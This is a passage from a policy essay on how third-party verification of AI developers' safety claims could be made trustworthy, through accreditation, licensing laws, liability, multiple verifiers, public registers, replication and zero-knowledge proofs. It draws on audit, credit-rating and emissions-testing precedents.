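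Brundage and colleagues want something similar for AI. They propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could hold auditors to account, for example by revoking their accreditation. The government would have final approval over its standards. They think a nonprofit could keep pace with the industry better than an agency could. A separate accreditation programme would have tiers and specialties, so an endorsement for information security wouldn't qualify an evaluator to certify chemical-weapons safeguards. Until such bodies exist, they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of audit quality.

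The small size of the field would help inspectors. If six developers each had two audits a year, inspectors could re-examine part of each of the twelve audits, whereas the PCAOB inspects only a fraction of the audits under its authority. No evaluator could then expect its weakest audit to escape inspection, and a stolen list of planned inspections would be useless because every audit would be on it.

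AI has no settled standard for how much evidence is enough. PCAOB inspectors compare auditors' working papers with detailed auditing standards that took decades to write. An inspector of the 99% test could confirm that the evaluator had kept its requests and scored the answers by its own rule, but would have little guidance for deciding whether 300 mostly blunt requests were adequate. The inspection body would also need staff who understand such tests, and would have to recruit them from the evaluators or the developers. I would still start it early and limit it to repeating samples of published evaluations, because the repeats would show which methods give stable results, and that would help in writing the standards.

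### Licensed verifiers in law

Legislators have begun to act on the idea without waiting for settled methods. The table compares the main laws and bills.

| Measure | Who approves verifiers | Independence | What a developer gains by passing | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A national authority designates notified bodies | From the system's provider, its competitors and others with an economic interest in it | Access to the EU market for some high-risk systems | In force; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
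| Great American AI Act | The director of CAISI licenses them | From "the artificial intelligence industry" | Compliance with a duty to undergo audits | Discussion draft of June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | A new under secretary of commerce licenses them | As above | Compliance with a similar duty | A bill, since revised |
| California SB 813 | The Government Operations Agency designates them | From the party under assessment | Evidence to use if someone sues over harm | Law since September 2026; criteria due by 2028 |
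| California AB 1405 | The same agency registers auditors | No interest likely to impair objectivity | No special protection | Law since September 2026; registry due by 2029 |

The EU's AI Act adopts the notified bodies of product law but uses them sparingly. Developers of most systems on its high-risk list, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, assess themselves. Notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices. General-purpose models fall under separate rules that don't involve notified bodies, so none would examine the 99% claim. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

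In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would make the largest frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, hire a licensed "independent verification organization" (IVO) within a year and every six months after that. To get a licence, a verifier would submit a plan of its tests and methods, and the director of CAISI would have to find every element adequate.

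Several provisions address weaknesses in voluntary audits. The developer must hand over unredacted records, and the verifier reports directly to the government, so the developer can't hide a refusal. If new information invalidates an earlier finding, the verifier has seven days to report it. The director can order extra audits to "reproduce or validate" findings, which would allow back-checks.

Two features of the draft worry me more. One is that the verifier has to answer a hard question. A developer passes if, given its precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Verifiers can test whether safeguards block 99% of requests, but they have no test for weighing the value of a new drug against a small chance of a massacre. Two competent verifiers could disagree about that without either making a mistake an inspector could identify.

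The meaning of independence is also unsettled. A verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry as a whole, which is stricter than the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1. But the draft leaves the details to regulations, and the developer still chooses and hires its verifier. A firm that earns all its income from AI developers has no obvious claim to be independent of their industry. Depending on how strictly the condition is read, it could exclude most of the firms that can do the work or none at all.

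A narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), followed on 23 July with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would require large developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they had followed their own safety framework. The auditor would not need a licence, but neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough.

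The June draft required the director to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous. The July text makes an exception if the verifier had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. This is fairer, though it may encourage verifiers to report every conceivable fault to protect themselves. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry, which comes close to checking the body that licenses them.

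Trahan has since revised the bill. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted it as one of three serious proposals before Congress, alongside Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would go furthest towards licensing the models themselves, by requiring approval before release. None has become law.

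California has moved faster but requires less. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September. Under one of them, SB 813, a state agency will designate verifiers with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). Verifiers may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. Developers don't have to use a designated verifier, and any that want to may have to wait a year or more, because the agency has until 2028 to write its criteria. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it the first of its kind in the nation and says it takes effect on 1 January.

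An early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Anyone injured by a certified model would have had to prove that the developer was careless despite the certificate. The bill stalled in 2025, and its supporters told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that they would change the legal protection. In the enacted version, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. I think the change was right. Under a presumption, developers would pay most for the verifier most likely to pass them, and a false pass would both expose people to an unsafe model and make it harder for those injured to win in court. Now a court can consider both the fact that a developer passed an audit and evidence that the audit was weak.

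The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before selling the kind of audit the law covers, and anyone may report misconduct by a registered auditor. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't seek or negotiate a job with a company while they are auditing it. That rule would have prohibited the job talks between Anthropic and one member of METR's assessment team, if the law had covered that work. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed that restriction.

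Registration is much weaker than accreditation, because an auditor can supply accurate information about itself and still be bad at the job. Even so, the agency estimated that running the scheme in an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analysis. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that more easily than a university group.

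Other states are at earlier stages. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study, due on 1 November, of whether to recommend a framework for verification organisations and license them. A bill in the New York State Assembly (2026) would have third parties verify that developers comply with the state's transparency and safety rules. Fathom, a nonprofit that wants verifiers to be licensed, promotes many of these proposals. Its approach is related to what theorists call regulatory markets. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by California's Office of Senate Floor Analyses, lists Fathom as the bill's source.

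Verifiers' findings also matter less if nobody can act on them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three proposals on this point. The June draft would let attorneys general ask a court to intervene. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or deter deployment of a model that assessors found unacceptably risky. OpenAI's proposal goes least far and would give the government an advisory role.

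### Liability for careless certification

A verifier that might have to pay for its mistakes has a reason to be careful even when nobody inspects it. Courts have long hesitated to extend this liability very far. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a New York court left accountants liable for fraud but refused to hold them liable for negligence to a lender who had relied on their report, because they could then have owed unlimited sums to people they had never heard of.

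The federal proposals would protect verifiers even more. Under both the June draft and the July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Following the regulations would rule out a finding of wilful misconduct. Under an equivalent rule for implants, PIP's patients would have had no claim against a certifier that carelessly failed to compare the company's gel purchases with its implant sales. The EU's AI Act takes nearly the opposite approach and requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state accepts the liability.

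There is a serious case for limiting evaluators' liability. METR's recent commitments of about $71 million would cover little of a $5 billion disaster, and an evaluator that could be ruined by one missed attack might refuse to test dangerous models. But complete immunity for carelessness would also remove the financial incentive that liability creates to test carefully. Suppose a careful test costs $100,000 more than a careless one, and a careless certificate has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster. If courts always recognised carelessness, an evaluator would save money by being careful whenever it stood to lose more than $10 million. If they recognised it only half the time, the figure would be $20 million. A liability cap somewhat above $20 million would preserve the incentive without exposing the evaluator to the whole $5 billion.

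Liability can make evaluators more reluctant to pass claims, because they can expect lawsuits over false passes but seldom over unfair refusals. Suppose a cautious evaluator starts to pass only 60% of true claims and 5% of false ones, instead of 90% and 20%. A pass would then raise belief in a claim from 50% to 92%, compared with 82% before. But a refusal would lower belief only to 30%, compared with 11% before, and more developers with sound safeguards would fail. Many people would accept that trade for claims about chemical weapons, but they might not for a claim about the accuracy of a translation tool.

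Good-faith evaluators also need protection from the developers they test. Someone who sends a model 300 requests for help with nerve agents probably breaks the developer's terms of use, and could lose their account or face a lawsuit. A safe harbour is a rule that shields such testing from legal action. Brundage and colleagues support targeted safe harbours, provided that the auditor follows established good practice and the safe harbour leaves no gap in liability. The liability condition matters because shielding an evaluator from the developer is different from shielding it from people who get hurt after relying on its work, as the immunity in the federal bills does. A law could easily provide the safe harbour without that immunity.

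Even well-designed liability would be slow. The Paris ruling against TÜV Rheinland came 11 years after inspectors uncovered the fraud at PIP, and it was possible only because the faulty implants could be examined. False certificates for AI safeguards may cause no visible harm for years and then contribute to a disaster that nobody can trace to one model. An evaluator has a more immediate reason to run its 300 requests properly if it expects someone to repeat 60 of them next month.

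## Competition among verifiers

A rival evaluator is an obvious choice to repeat those 60 requests. Part of the appeal of a market with many verifiers is that they catch one another's mistakes and careless firms lose work to careful ones. But "competition" can mean two arrangements with nearly opposite effects. If verifiers compete for a developer's business, the developer picks one and the others never see the claim. A developer that wants a pass then has reason to pick a lenient verifier, and strict ones lose work. If several verifiers instead check the same claim and publish their findings, a lenient verifier risks being publicly contradicted by a stricter one.

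### Three attempts at one certificate

Verifier shopping means choosing a verifier, or publishing only one verifier's report, because the finding is favourable. It works even if every verifier is honest. Suppose three verifiers, like the honest one in the earlier calculations, each pass 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and make their mistakes independently. A developer whose safeguards fall short of the claimed 99% hires all three in private and publishes any pass. All three refuse with probability 0.8³, or 51%, so the false claim gets a certificate 49% of the time, while a true claim would almost always get one.

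The likelihood ratio falls from 4.5 to 2.0. A hospital that was 50% confident in the claim should become 67% confident, but if it doesn't know about the other two tests, it will become 82% confident. Shopping for a verifier is also cheap for a large developer. If each test costs $200,000, a developer with a false claim spends about $490,000 on average if it stops at the first pass or after three refusals.

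The same three verifiers are far more useful if the certificate depends on all of their findings.

| Rule for issuing the certificate | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a pass, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier, one test | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| Any one of three, other reports hidden | 99.9% | 49% | 2.0 | 67% |
| At least two of three | 97% | 10% | 9.3 | 90% |
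| All three | 73% | 0.8% | 91 | 99% |

Requiring all three verifiers to agree makes a pass very strong evidence, but 27% of developers with sound safeguards fail. That failure rate may be acceptable for safeguards against chemical weapons. A majority rule is less demanding, and it passes more true claims and fewer false ones than a single verifier does, but it adds the cost of two more tests.

These gains depend on the verifiers making different mistakes. If the three always err together, the second and third passes add nothing and the ratio stays at 4.5 under every rule. Shopping also becomes pointless, because the other two would repeat the first verifier's refusal. If a common flaw makes the three reach identical findings 10% of the time, and they are otherwise independent, the ratio for three passes drops from 91 to 27. At 30%, it drops to 12.

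### The reputation argument

Defenders of competition for custom reply that a verifier selling easy passes would ruin its own name. Thomas McGuire, a former executive at the rating agency Moody's, called the agency's track record "our bread and butter" in a 1995 remark that Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, quote. Spelled out, the argument is:

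1. People discover a verifier's errors.
2. They trace those errors to the verifier, and don't just blame the company it checked.
3. Whoever chooses the verifier wants accuracy, or needs the trust of people who do.
4. So a lenient verifier loses more business than it gains.

The collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, only partly supports the claim that the market punishes bad auditors, although it is the example people usually cite as proof. Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States until it collapsed in 2002, after admitting that its staff had shredded documents about Enron.

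Most errors probably stay hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses Andersen's fall to estimate how much fraud normally goes undetected. The fall gave new auditors, journalists and short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) strong reasons to look hard at Andersen's former clients. Suppose this scrutiny exposed old frauds at 3% of those clients, while similar frauds came to light at only 1% of other companies. If fraud had been equally common in both groups, people were catching at most a third of it at the other companies. The paper's best estimate is also a third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The true share may be lower, because the extra scrutiny must have missed some frauds. The data cover alleged fraud and misreporting, since such cases usually settle before a court rules on intent.

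In the earlier example from Strausz's model, if only a third of false certificates were caught instead of all of them, the discount factor needed for honesty would rise from 0.857 to 0.947. The share caught may be even lower for AI safeguards, because a company that invents profits tends to run short of cash eventually, while weak safeguards often leave no such trace.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, the media and industry regulators played a large part in detecting them, and investors, auditors and the SEC were not the main detectors. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or stood to receive a reward. AI evaluators' reputations for accuracy may therefore depend on whether developers' employees feel free to talk.

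### Whether the market blamed Andersen

Investors seemed at first to blame Enron's auditor, Andersen, for the company's false accounts. Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, found that the shares of Andersen's other clients fell in the three days after the firm admitted shredding documents. According to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies’ market value* (2002), shares of the 284 clients in the study lost 2% on average, and those of clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron, lost 4%. Investors seem to have discounted the Houston office's audits more heavily because it was most at fault.

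But Houston's economy depends heavily on oil, and Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, point out that oil prices dropped sharply at the same time. They also point out that Andersen's clients were in a different mix of industries from its rivals' clients. Together, these two facts account for the worse returns of Andersen's clients, both overall and in Houston. Two other Enron-related events also gave little support for a reputation effect.

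Andersen's work also seems to have been about as good as that of the competitors that took over its clients. *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (Eisenberg and Macey, 2004) examined how often about 1,000 large companies had to restate their accounts from 1997 to 2001. After controlling for size, region, time and industry, it found no evidence that Andersen's clients restated their accounts more or less often than clients of other large auditors. *Did the Waste Management Audit Failures Signal Lower Firm-Wide Audit Quality* likewise found no lower quality on average, but it did find signs of more aggressive accounting among clients with a high risk of lawsuits. When one spectacular failure can destroy a verifier's reputation, the verifier has an incentive to avoid such failures, but this is weaker than an incentive to be accurate in everyday work.

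The evidence on what clients wanted is mixed. An SEC investigation into Andersen's audits of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company, became public in April 1998, according to CNN Money's *Andersen wrong on audits* (2001). In June 2001 the SEC censured Andersen, which accepted a $7 million penalty and an injunction without admitting or denying the allegations. Andersen still audited about a fifth of large listed US companies that year, so three years of bad publicity had evidently not driven most of these clients away. Skinner and Srinivasan's *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* explains that changing auditors is expensive because a company has to search for a new one, which then has to learn the business from scratch.

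Clients behaved differently after the Enron scandal damaged Andersen's reputation. Asthana, Balsam and Krishnan (2007), in *Audit Firm Reputation, Auditor Switches, And Client Stock Price Reactions*, found that clients with the best corporate governance and the largest share-price losses tended to leave early, while those with the closest ties to Andersen stayed longer. A client's share price rose when it announced that it was leaving. So companies do care about an auditor's reputation when investors penalize them for a bad one. An AI developer would feel similar pressure only if hospitals and insurers refused certificates from a discredited evaluator.

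Both the market and a criminal case drove Arthur Andersen out of auditing. Federal prosecutors indicted the firm, and a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already stopped auditing.

Reputation may be a stronger incentive for people than for firms. About twenty years after the scandal, Brigham Young University reported that 0.8% of the clients of former Andersen auditors had later restated their accounts, compared with 2.3% of their peers' clients. Timothy Seidel, one of the researchers, thinks this is partly because the former Andersen auditors wanted to redeem themselves. Another possibility is that only the better Andersen auditors kept their careers.

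### Emissions tests in New York

The reputation argument is weakest where the customer wants a pass and nobody else is watching closely, as in car inspection. New York State requires emissions tests and licenses private businesses, mostly garages, to carry them out. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations couldn't compete on price, but they could still attract customers by passing cars. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, and a garage earns far more from a regular customer's repairs than from the test.

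For each station, Bennett and colleagues counted the rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after controls for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so this means that for each nearby rival, a station passed about one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

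Crowded districts might differ from quiet ones in other ways, so the most convincing evidence comes from comparing types of station and car. Some 442 stations tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars or a university's vans. They had no customers to lose, and nearby rivals didn't make them more lenient. The effect also appeared only in cars built before 2001, whose results were easier to manipulate because the rules allowed them two incomplete self-checks instead of one.

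Stations in their first year responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. New stations with no rivals nearby were, if anything, slightly stricter than average. AI evaluation is a young field, and an evaluator looking for its first large client is in much the same position as a new station with rivals nearby.

The result for newer cars, however, suggests that competition does little harm when inspectors have little room to bend the outcome. In the 99% test, evaluators could bend the outcome mainly through how they choose requests and score partial answers. Drawing requests at random and using a written scoring rule would leave rival evaluators less room for leniency. Raising the standard is no substitute for these limits. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles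 newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

Moody's and S&P long dominated the rating of American corporate bonds. Fitch, a smaller agency, expanded through mergers and hiring. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn used these differences to study how Moody's and S&P responded to the competition.

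Their ratings became more generous where Fitch gained ground. A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step higher rating for about one company in five, or one in nine with stricter controls. Ratings also became less informative. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two groups were equally likely to default.

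Becker and Milbourn think the more likely explanation is that competition reduced the future profits that a good reputation protects, so accuracy was worth less to the agencies, as Strausz's model predicts. Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation because S&P and Moody's rate nearly all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this finding in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* An industry whose companies were becoming sounder might both attract Fitch and earn better ratings, without any leniency. After controlling for unobserved industry effects of this sort, Bae and colleagues found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. Becker and Milbourn had also tried to deal with this problem, for example by predicting Fitch's later growth from its 1995 market shares, and their result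 held. The size of the effect therefore remains in doubt.

A new competitor can also be stricter than the incumbent. *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market*, by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, studies S&P's entry into the rating of insurance companies. In its model, a monopoly agency groups companies of different quality into broad grades. The better companies in each grade then have a reason to pay for a stricter rating that sets them apart, which the entrant supplies. A developer whose safeguards block 99.99% of requests might likewise seek out a verifier known to be strict, though this helps only if relying parties know which verifier is stricter.

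The evidence on government bond ratings is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings from 2000 to 2016 and found that S&P and Moody's became more generous after Fitch gained market share, but less generous after DBRS, another agency, did. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

Becker and Milbourn themselves cite research on stock analysts in which competition improved accuracy. Investors who use the analysts' forecasts pay for them indirectly, and a quarterly forecast soon turns out right or wrong. Bond ratings are paid for by the issuer, and a bond may take ten or twenty years to mature. Evaluations of AI safeguards are more like bond ratings, since developers choose their evaluators and failures may take years to appear.

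### Regulatory markets

One school of thought wants to keep private competition but have the government set a floor under it. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry lacks the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. Their proposal divides the work as follows:

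- The government sets the outcome, for example a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a "reasonably low incidence of accidents" in self-driving cars.
- Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve it.
- Companies must buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator of their choice.
- The government audits the regulators against the outcome it set.

In the running example, the government might require safeguards to block at least 99% of chemical-weapons requests. One private regulator might test each model with 300 new requests every month, and another might build software that samples attacks continuously. Developers would favour whichever regulator was cheaper or less disruptive, so private regulators would have a reason to invest in better methods. Hadfield and Clark doubt that the public sector would develop such technology.

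One objection is that developers would instead favour the most lenient regulator. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, answers that regulators would not compete on how well they achieve public goals, because those that fell short would lose their licences. Yet New York's emissions stations were more lenient when they had more rivals, even though the state licensed them, carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010 and revoked 66 licences that year. Supporters can reply that New York checked whether stations followed a prescribed procedure, whereas a regulatory market would judge each regulator by results.

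That reply works for harms that happen often. A government can count fraudulent transactions every month, but it can't wait for disasters to judge a regulator. Suppose a good regulator keeps the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 per developer each year, and a bad one lets it rise to 1 in 100. If each oversees five developers for ten years, the good regulator has a 95% chance of seeing no catastrophe and the bad one has a 61% chance, so a clean decade would barely distinguish them. The government would have to measure something more frequent, such as the block rate in a repeated test, and would need its own skilled testers. It would need fewer of them than if it did all the testing, but it would still face the shortage of public expertise that motivates the proposal.

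The required outcomes may also be too vague. If a law requires "reasonably low" risk, a private regulator has to decide what is reasonable, recreating the democratic gap that Hadfield and Clark want to close. A numerical target avoids this where one exists. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't work or be appropriate in all circumstances.

*Both eyes open* (2023), which models such a market with game theory, discusses whether enough private regulators would exist and whether AI companies would buy them up. A licence could forbid such takeovers, but it could not make start-ups profitable when they have only a handful of possible clients.

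Recent American proposals borrow the idea but often make participation voluntary. In the model that Fathom promotes, developers opt in to verification in return for a trusted signal and more legal clarity. According to Fathom, Connecticut's legislature has passed a pilot of this kind. A compulsory scheme would limit developers to choosing among regulators that met the government's minimum standards, while a voluntary one would also let them forgo verification if every regulator was too strict.

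### How many independent verifiers there are

Competition of either sort needs several capable verifiers, and AI has so few that a single one, METR, has assessed four of the leading developers. Brundage and colleagues say that quickly increasing the number of auditors without lowering quality is one of the field's most urgent challenges.

In a small field, a developer has a harder time shopping around because it soon runs out of evaluators to try, and those it has tried may know one another. But evaluators depend more on each developer's goodwill. An evaluator with six possible clients loses a sixth of its market if it offends one. Punishing a bad evaluator also does more harm to everyone else. Eisenberg and Macey observe that the prosecution of Andersen removed one of the few firms able to audit many large companies, and a regulator with only four AI evaluators to call on might hesitate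 to ban one.

The evaluators are also less independent than they appear. The ties of staff, donors and common standards described earlier can spread blind spots as well as good methods. If every evaluator has learned to disguise harmful requests in the same few ways, all of them will miss a different kind of attack, and three passes will provide little more assurance than one.

A developer or government institute could measure how far evaluators' errors overlap by deliberately weakening a model's safeguards in 100 different ways and asking three evaluators to look for the faults without consulting one another. If each missed 20 and their errors were independent, all three would miss about one of the 100 faults. If all three missed the same ten, a certificate from all of them would deserve much less confidence than the 99% in the table.

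Choosing verifiers with different backgrounds should reduce the overlap. A government institute with classified knowledge of weapons, a commercial security firm and a nonprofit safety laboratory are less likely to make the same mistake than three safety laboratories are. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some expertise could form consortia. A consortium has a wider range of expertise than one firm, but if it publishes only a joint verdict, readers can't see whether its members disagreed.

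### Rules that limit shopping

The simplest rule would require the developer and the evaluator to record the claim, the model version and the planned method in a public register before any test begins. Medical journals introduced a similar requirement in 2005, when they began to refuse reports of drug trials that had not been registered in advance. If the register showed three tests of the 99% claim and the developer published one pass, readers could reasonably assume that the other two were refusals, because a developer with three passes would have good reason to publish them all. Their belief in the claim should then be 7%, not 82%.

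A test can also stop for innocent reasons, such as a dispute over access or a shortage of staff, so the register should record why each one ended. The register would still miss informal approaches. A developer can ask five evaluators informally how they would score a partial answer and then hire the most lenient one. The standard terms of engagement that Brundage and colleagues recommend would help, because a developer can't choose an evaluator for its easy scoring if every evaluator has to use the same scoring rule.

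Publishing every report reveals more than registration does, because readers can see how many verifiers passed the claim and why the others did not. If two verifiers passed it and one refused, the probability that the claim is true would be 72%, assuming independent errors. The reasons might matter more than the count. If the verifier that refused included a log of 30 disguised requests that got through, two passes based on direct requests would barely weaken its finding. The published reports would have to leave out the working attacks, as would any report on chemical weapons.

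Assignment by a third party, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment, would prevent shopping more directly than either rule, because the developer would not choose its evaluator. But it would not reduce the mistakes that evaluators share, so whoever assigns them should avoid always picking from the same group.

Another defence comes from credit ratings. S&P and Moody's discourage shopping for corporate ratings by rating bonds that nobody has paid them to rate. An AI evaluator could similarly test every major public model through ordinary customer accounts and publish all the results, so that a developer could not suppress an unwelcome finding by hiring someone else. But the agencies can do this only because listed companies publish detailed accounts. Issuers of more complex securities could avoid a rating by withholding information, and AI developers can likewise avoid evaluation by withholding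 unreleased models and internal records.

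## Proofs and hardware that reduce the need for a trusted verifier

All the remedies so far aim to produce a trustworthy verifier. Developers could instead make some claims checkable by anyone, so that the relying party wouldn't have to trust a verifier. They could attach a mathematical proof to a test result, run the test on hardware that signs a record of what it ran, or let outsiders repeat the test.

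Proofs and secure hardware depend on fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short number computed from a file, such as a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). In practice, nobody can alter the file without changing the fingerprint. A developer that publishes a model's fingerprint commits itself to that model without revealing it.

| Route | A claim it can establish | Whom the relying party still trusts |
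|---|---|---|
| Open replication | This published model blocks all 300 requests in this published test | The test maker, and whoever repeated the test |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The model with this fingerprint got this score on the test with that fingerprint | The test maker, the authors of the proof software, and whoever says that customers get the same model |
| Secure hardware | The same, and that the tested model also wrote this answer | The test maker, the chip maker, and whoever guards the machine |

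### Repeating the test

Replication needs no new technology if the developer publishes the weights. A hospital can download the model, send it the 300 requests and count the blocks itself, using about as much computing as the original test. If it then uses that copy, it knows it is running the model it tested. But anyone who can download a model can also remove its safeguards, so replication is easiest for the models whose safeguards do least to stop a determined attacker.

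Developers rarely release enough for outsiders to repeat their work. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims by 12 model makers and found that only 21% could be verified directly from the material released with them.

Even if a checker has the model's weights and reruns it, the text can differ from that of an honest original run. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions matters. If a machine rounds to whole numbers at each step, 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 1,000, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1,001. Different chips add in different orders, and one changed word can alter the rest of an answer. *TOPLOC*, a checking method from 2025, compares short summaries of the model's internal values and tolerates small differences. The summaries take 258 bytes per 32 tokens, and checking them is faster than the original run but still requires the weights.

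Replication takes auditors less work if the developer runs the whole test and each auditor repeats a small part, as in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026). A public program generates the test requests from a random number, such as a lottery result, drawn after the developer has fixed its model. Suppose the developer commits to its results for 30,000 requests and reports that 99% were blocked, when the true figure was 98%. It must have misreported at least 300 results, and an auditor who repeats 300 requests chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of those. In general, checking a rate to within a gap g takes the developer on the order of 1/g² evaluations, but each auditor only about 1/g.

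This saving depends on where the requests come from and how the answers are scored. If the requests come from real use, Couteau and colleagues prove that the auditor must collect on the order of 1/g² fresh samples itself, however much the developer helps. The auditor and developer must also score answers almost identically, with an average disagreement below half the gap. For a gap of one percentage point, disagreeing about two of the three partial answers in the earlier test of 300 would exceed that limit. Anyone could also regenerate the requests and find the ones that worked, so the method suits claims about accuracy better than claims about chemical weapons.

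### Proofs about a hidden model

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a computation gave a certain result while keeping part of it, such as the weights, secret. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the building blocks, which fit together like this:

1. The developer publishes the model's fingerprint.
2. It rewrites the model's arithmetic as equations between whole numbers. Steps that are awkward to write as equations become lookups in a fixed table.
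3. It runs the model, records every intermediate value and commits to those values too.
4. It proves that the values satisfy the equations by answering random challenges that it couldn't have prepared for.
5. Anyone can check the answers, with far less computing than it took to make the proof.

The challenges often use a method called sumcheck. Most of a model's work is multiplying matrices, which means adding up long lists of products, so the developer has to prove that 2^n terms add up to some value v. This takes n rounds, or about 30 for a billion terms. In each round, the developer sends a polynomial of low degree d that is supposed to summarise the remaining terms. The checker picks a random number, and the next round has to agree with the polynomial's value at that number. A false polynomial can match the true one at no more than d points, so if d is 3 and the checker picks from 2^124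 numbers, it passes a round with probability at most 3/2^124. In practice, the developer computes the random numbers from a fingerprint of the messages so far, so anyone can check the proof later without contacting the developer.

Until recently, proofs took too long to be practical for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, or about 0.02 seconds per token. The hardware differed, so better methods may not explain the whole improvement.

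A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. At that price, proving all 300 answers in the 99% test would cost about $19, far less than the $200,000 fee assumed earlier. But proving every answer that customers receive would multiply the developer's computing bill by about fifty. The developer could instead prove one answer in 1,000, picked at random after it had sent them all, which would add about 5% to the bill.

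Sable doesn't hide the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them, so the system suits models that are already public. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November, does hide them and works on a model with 400 billion weights. Its overhead is higher, at 70 to 95 times the compute needed to run the model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

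Other systems prove a test score directly. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes proofs that a reported score came from the committed model and a declared test set. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets an auditor choose the inputs. Xia and colleagues report that, for a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations on 512 tokens took 131 seconds and checking the proof took less than half a second.

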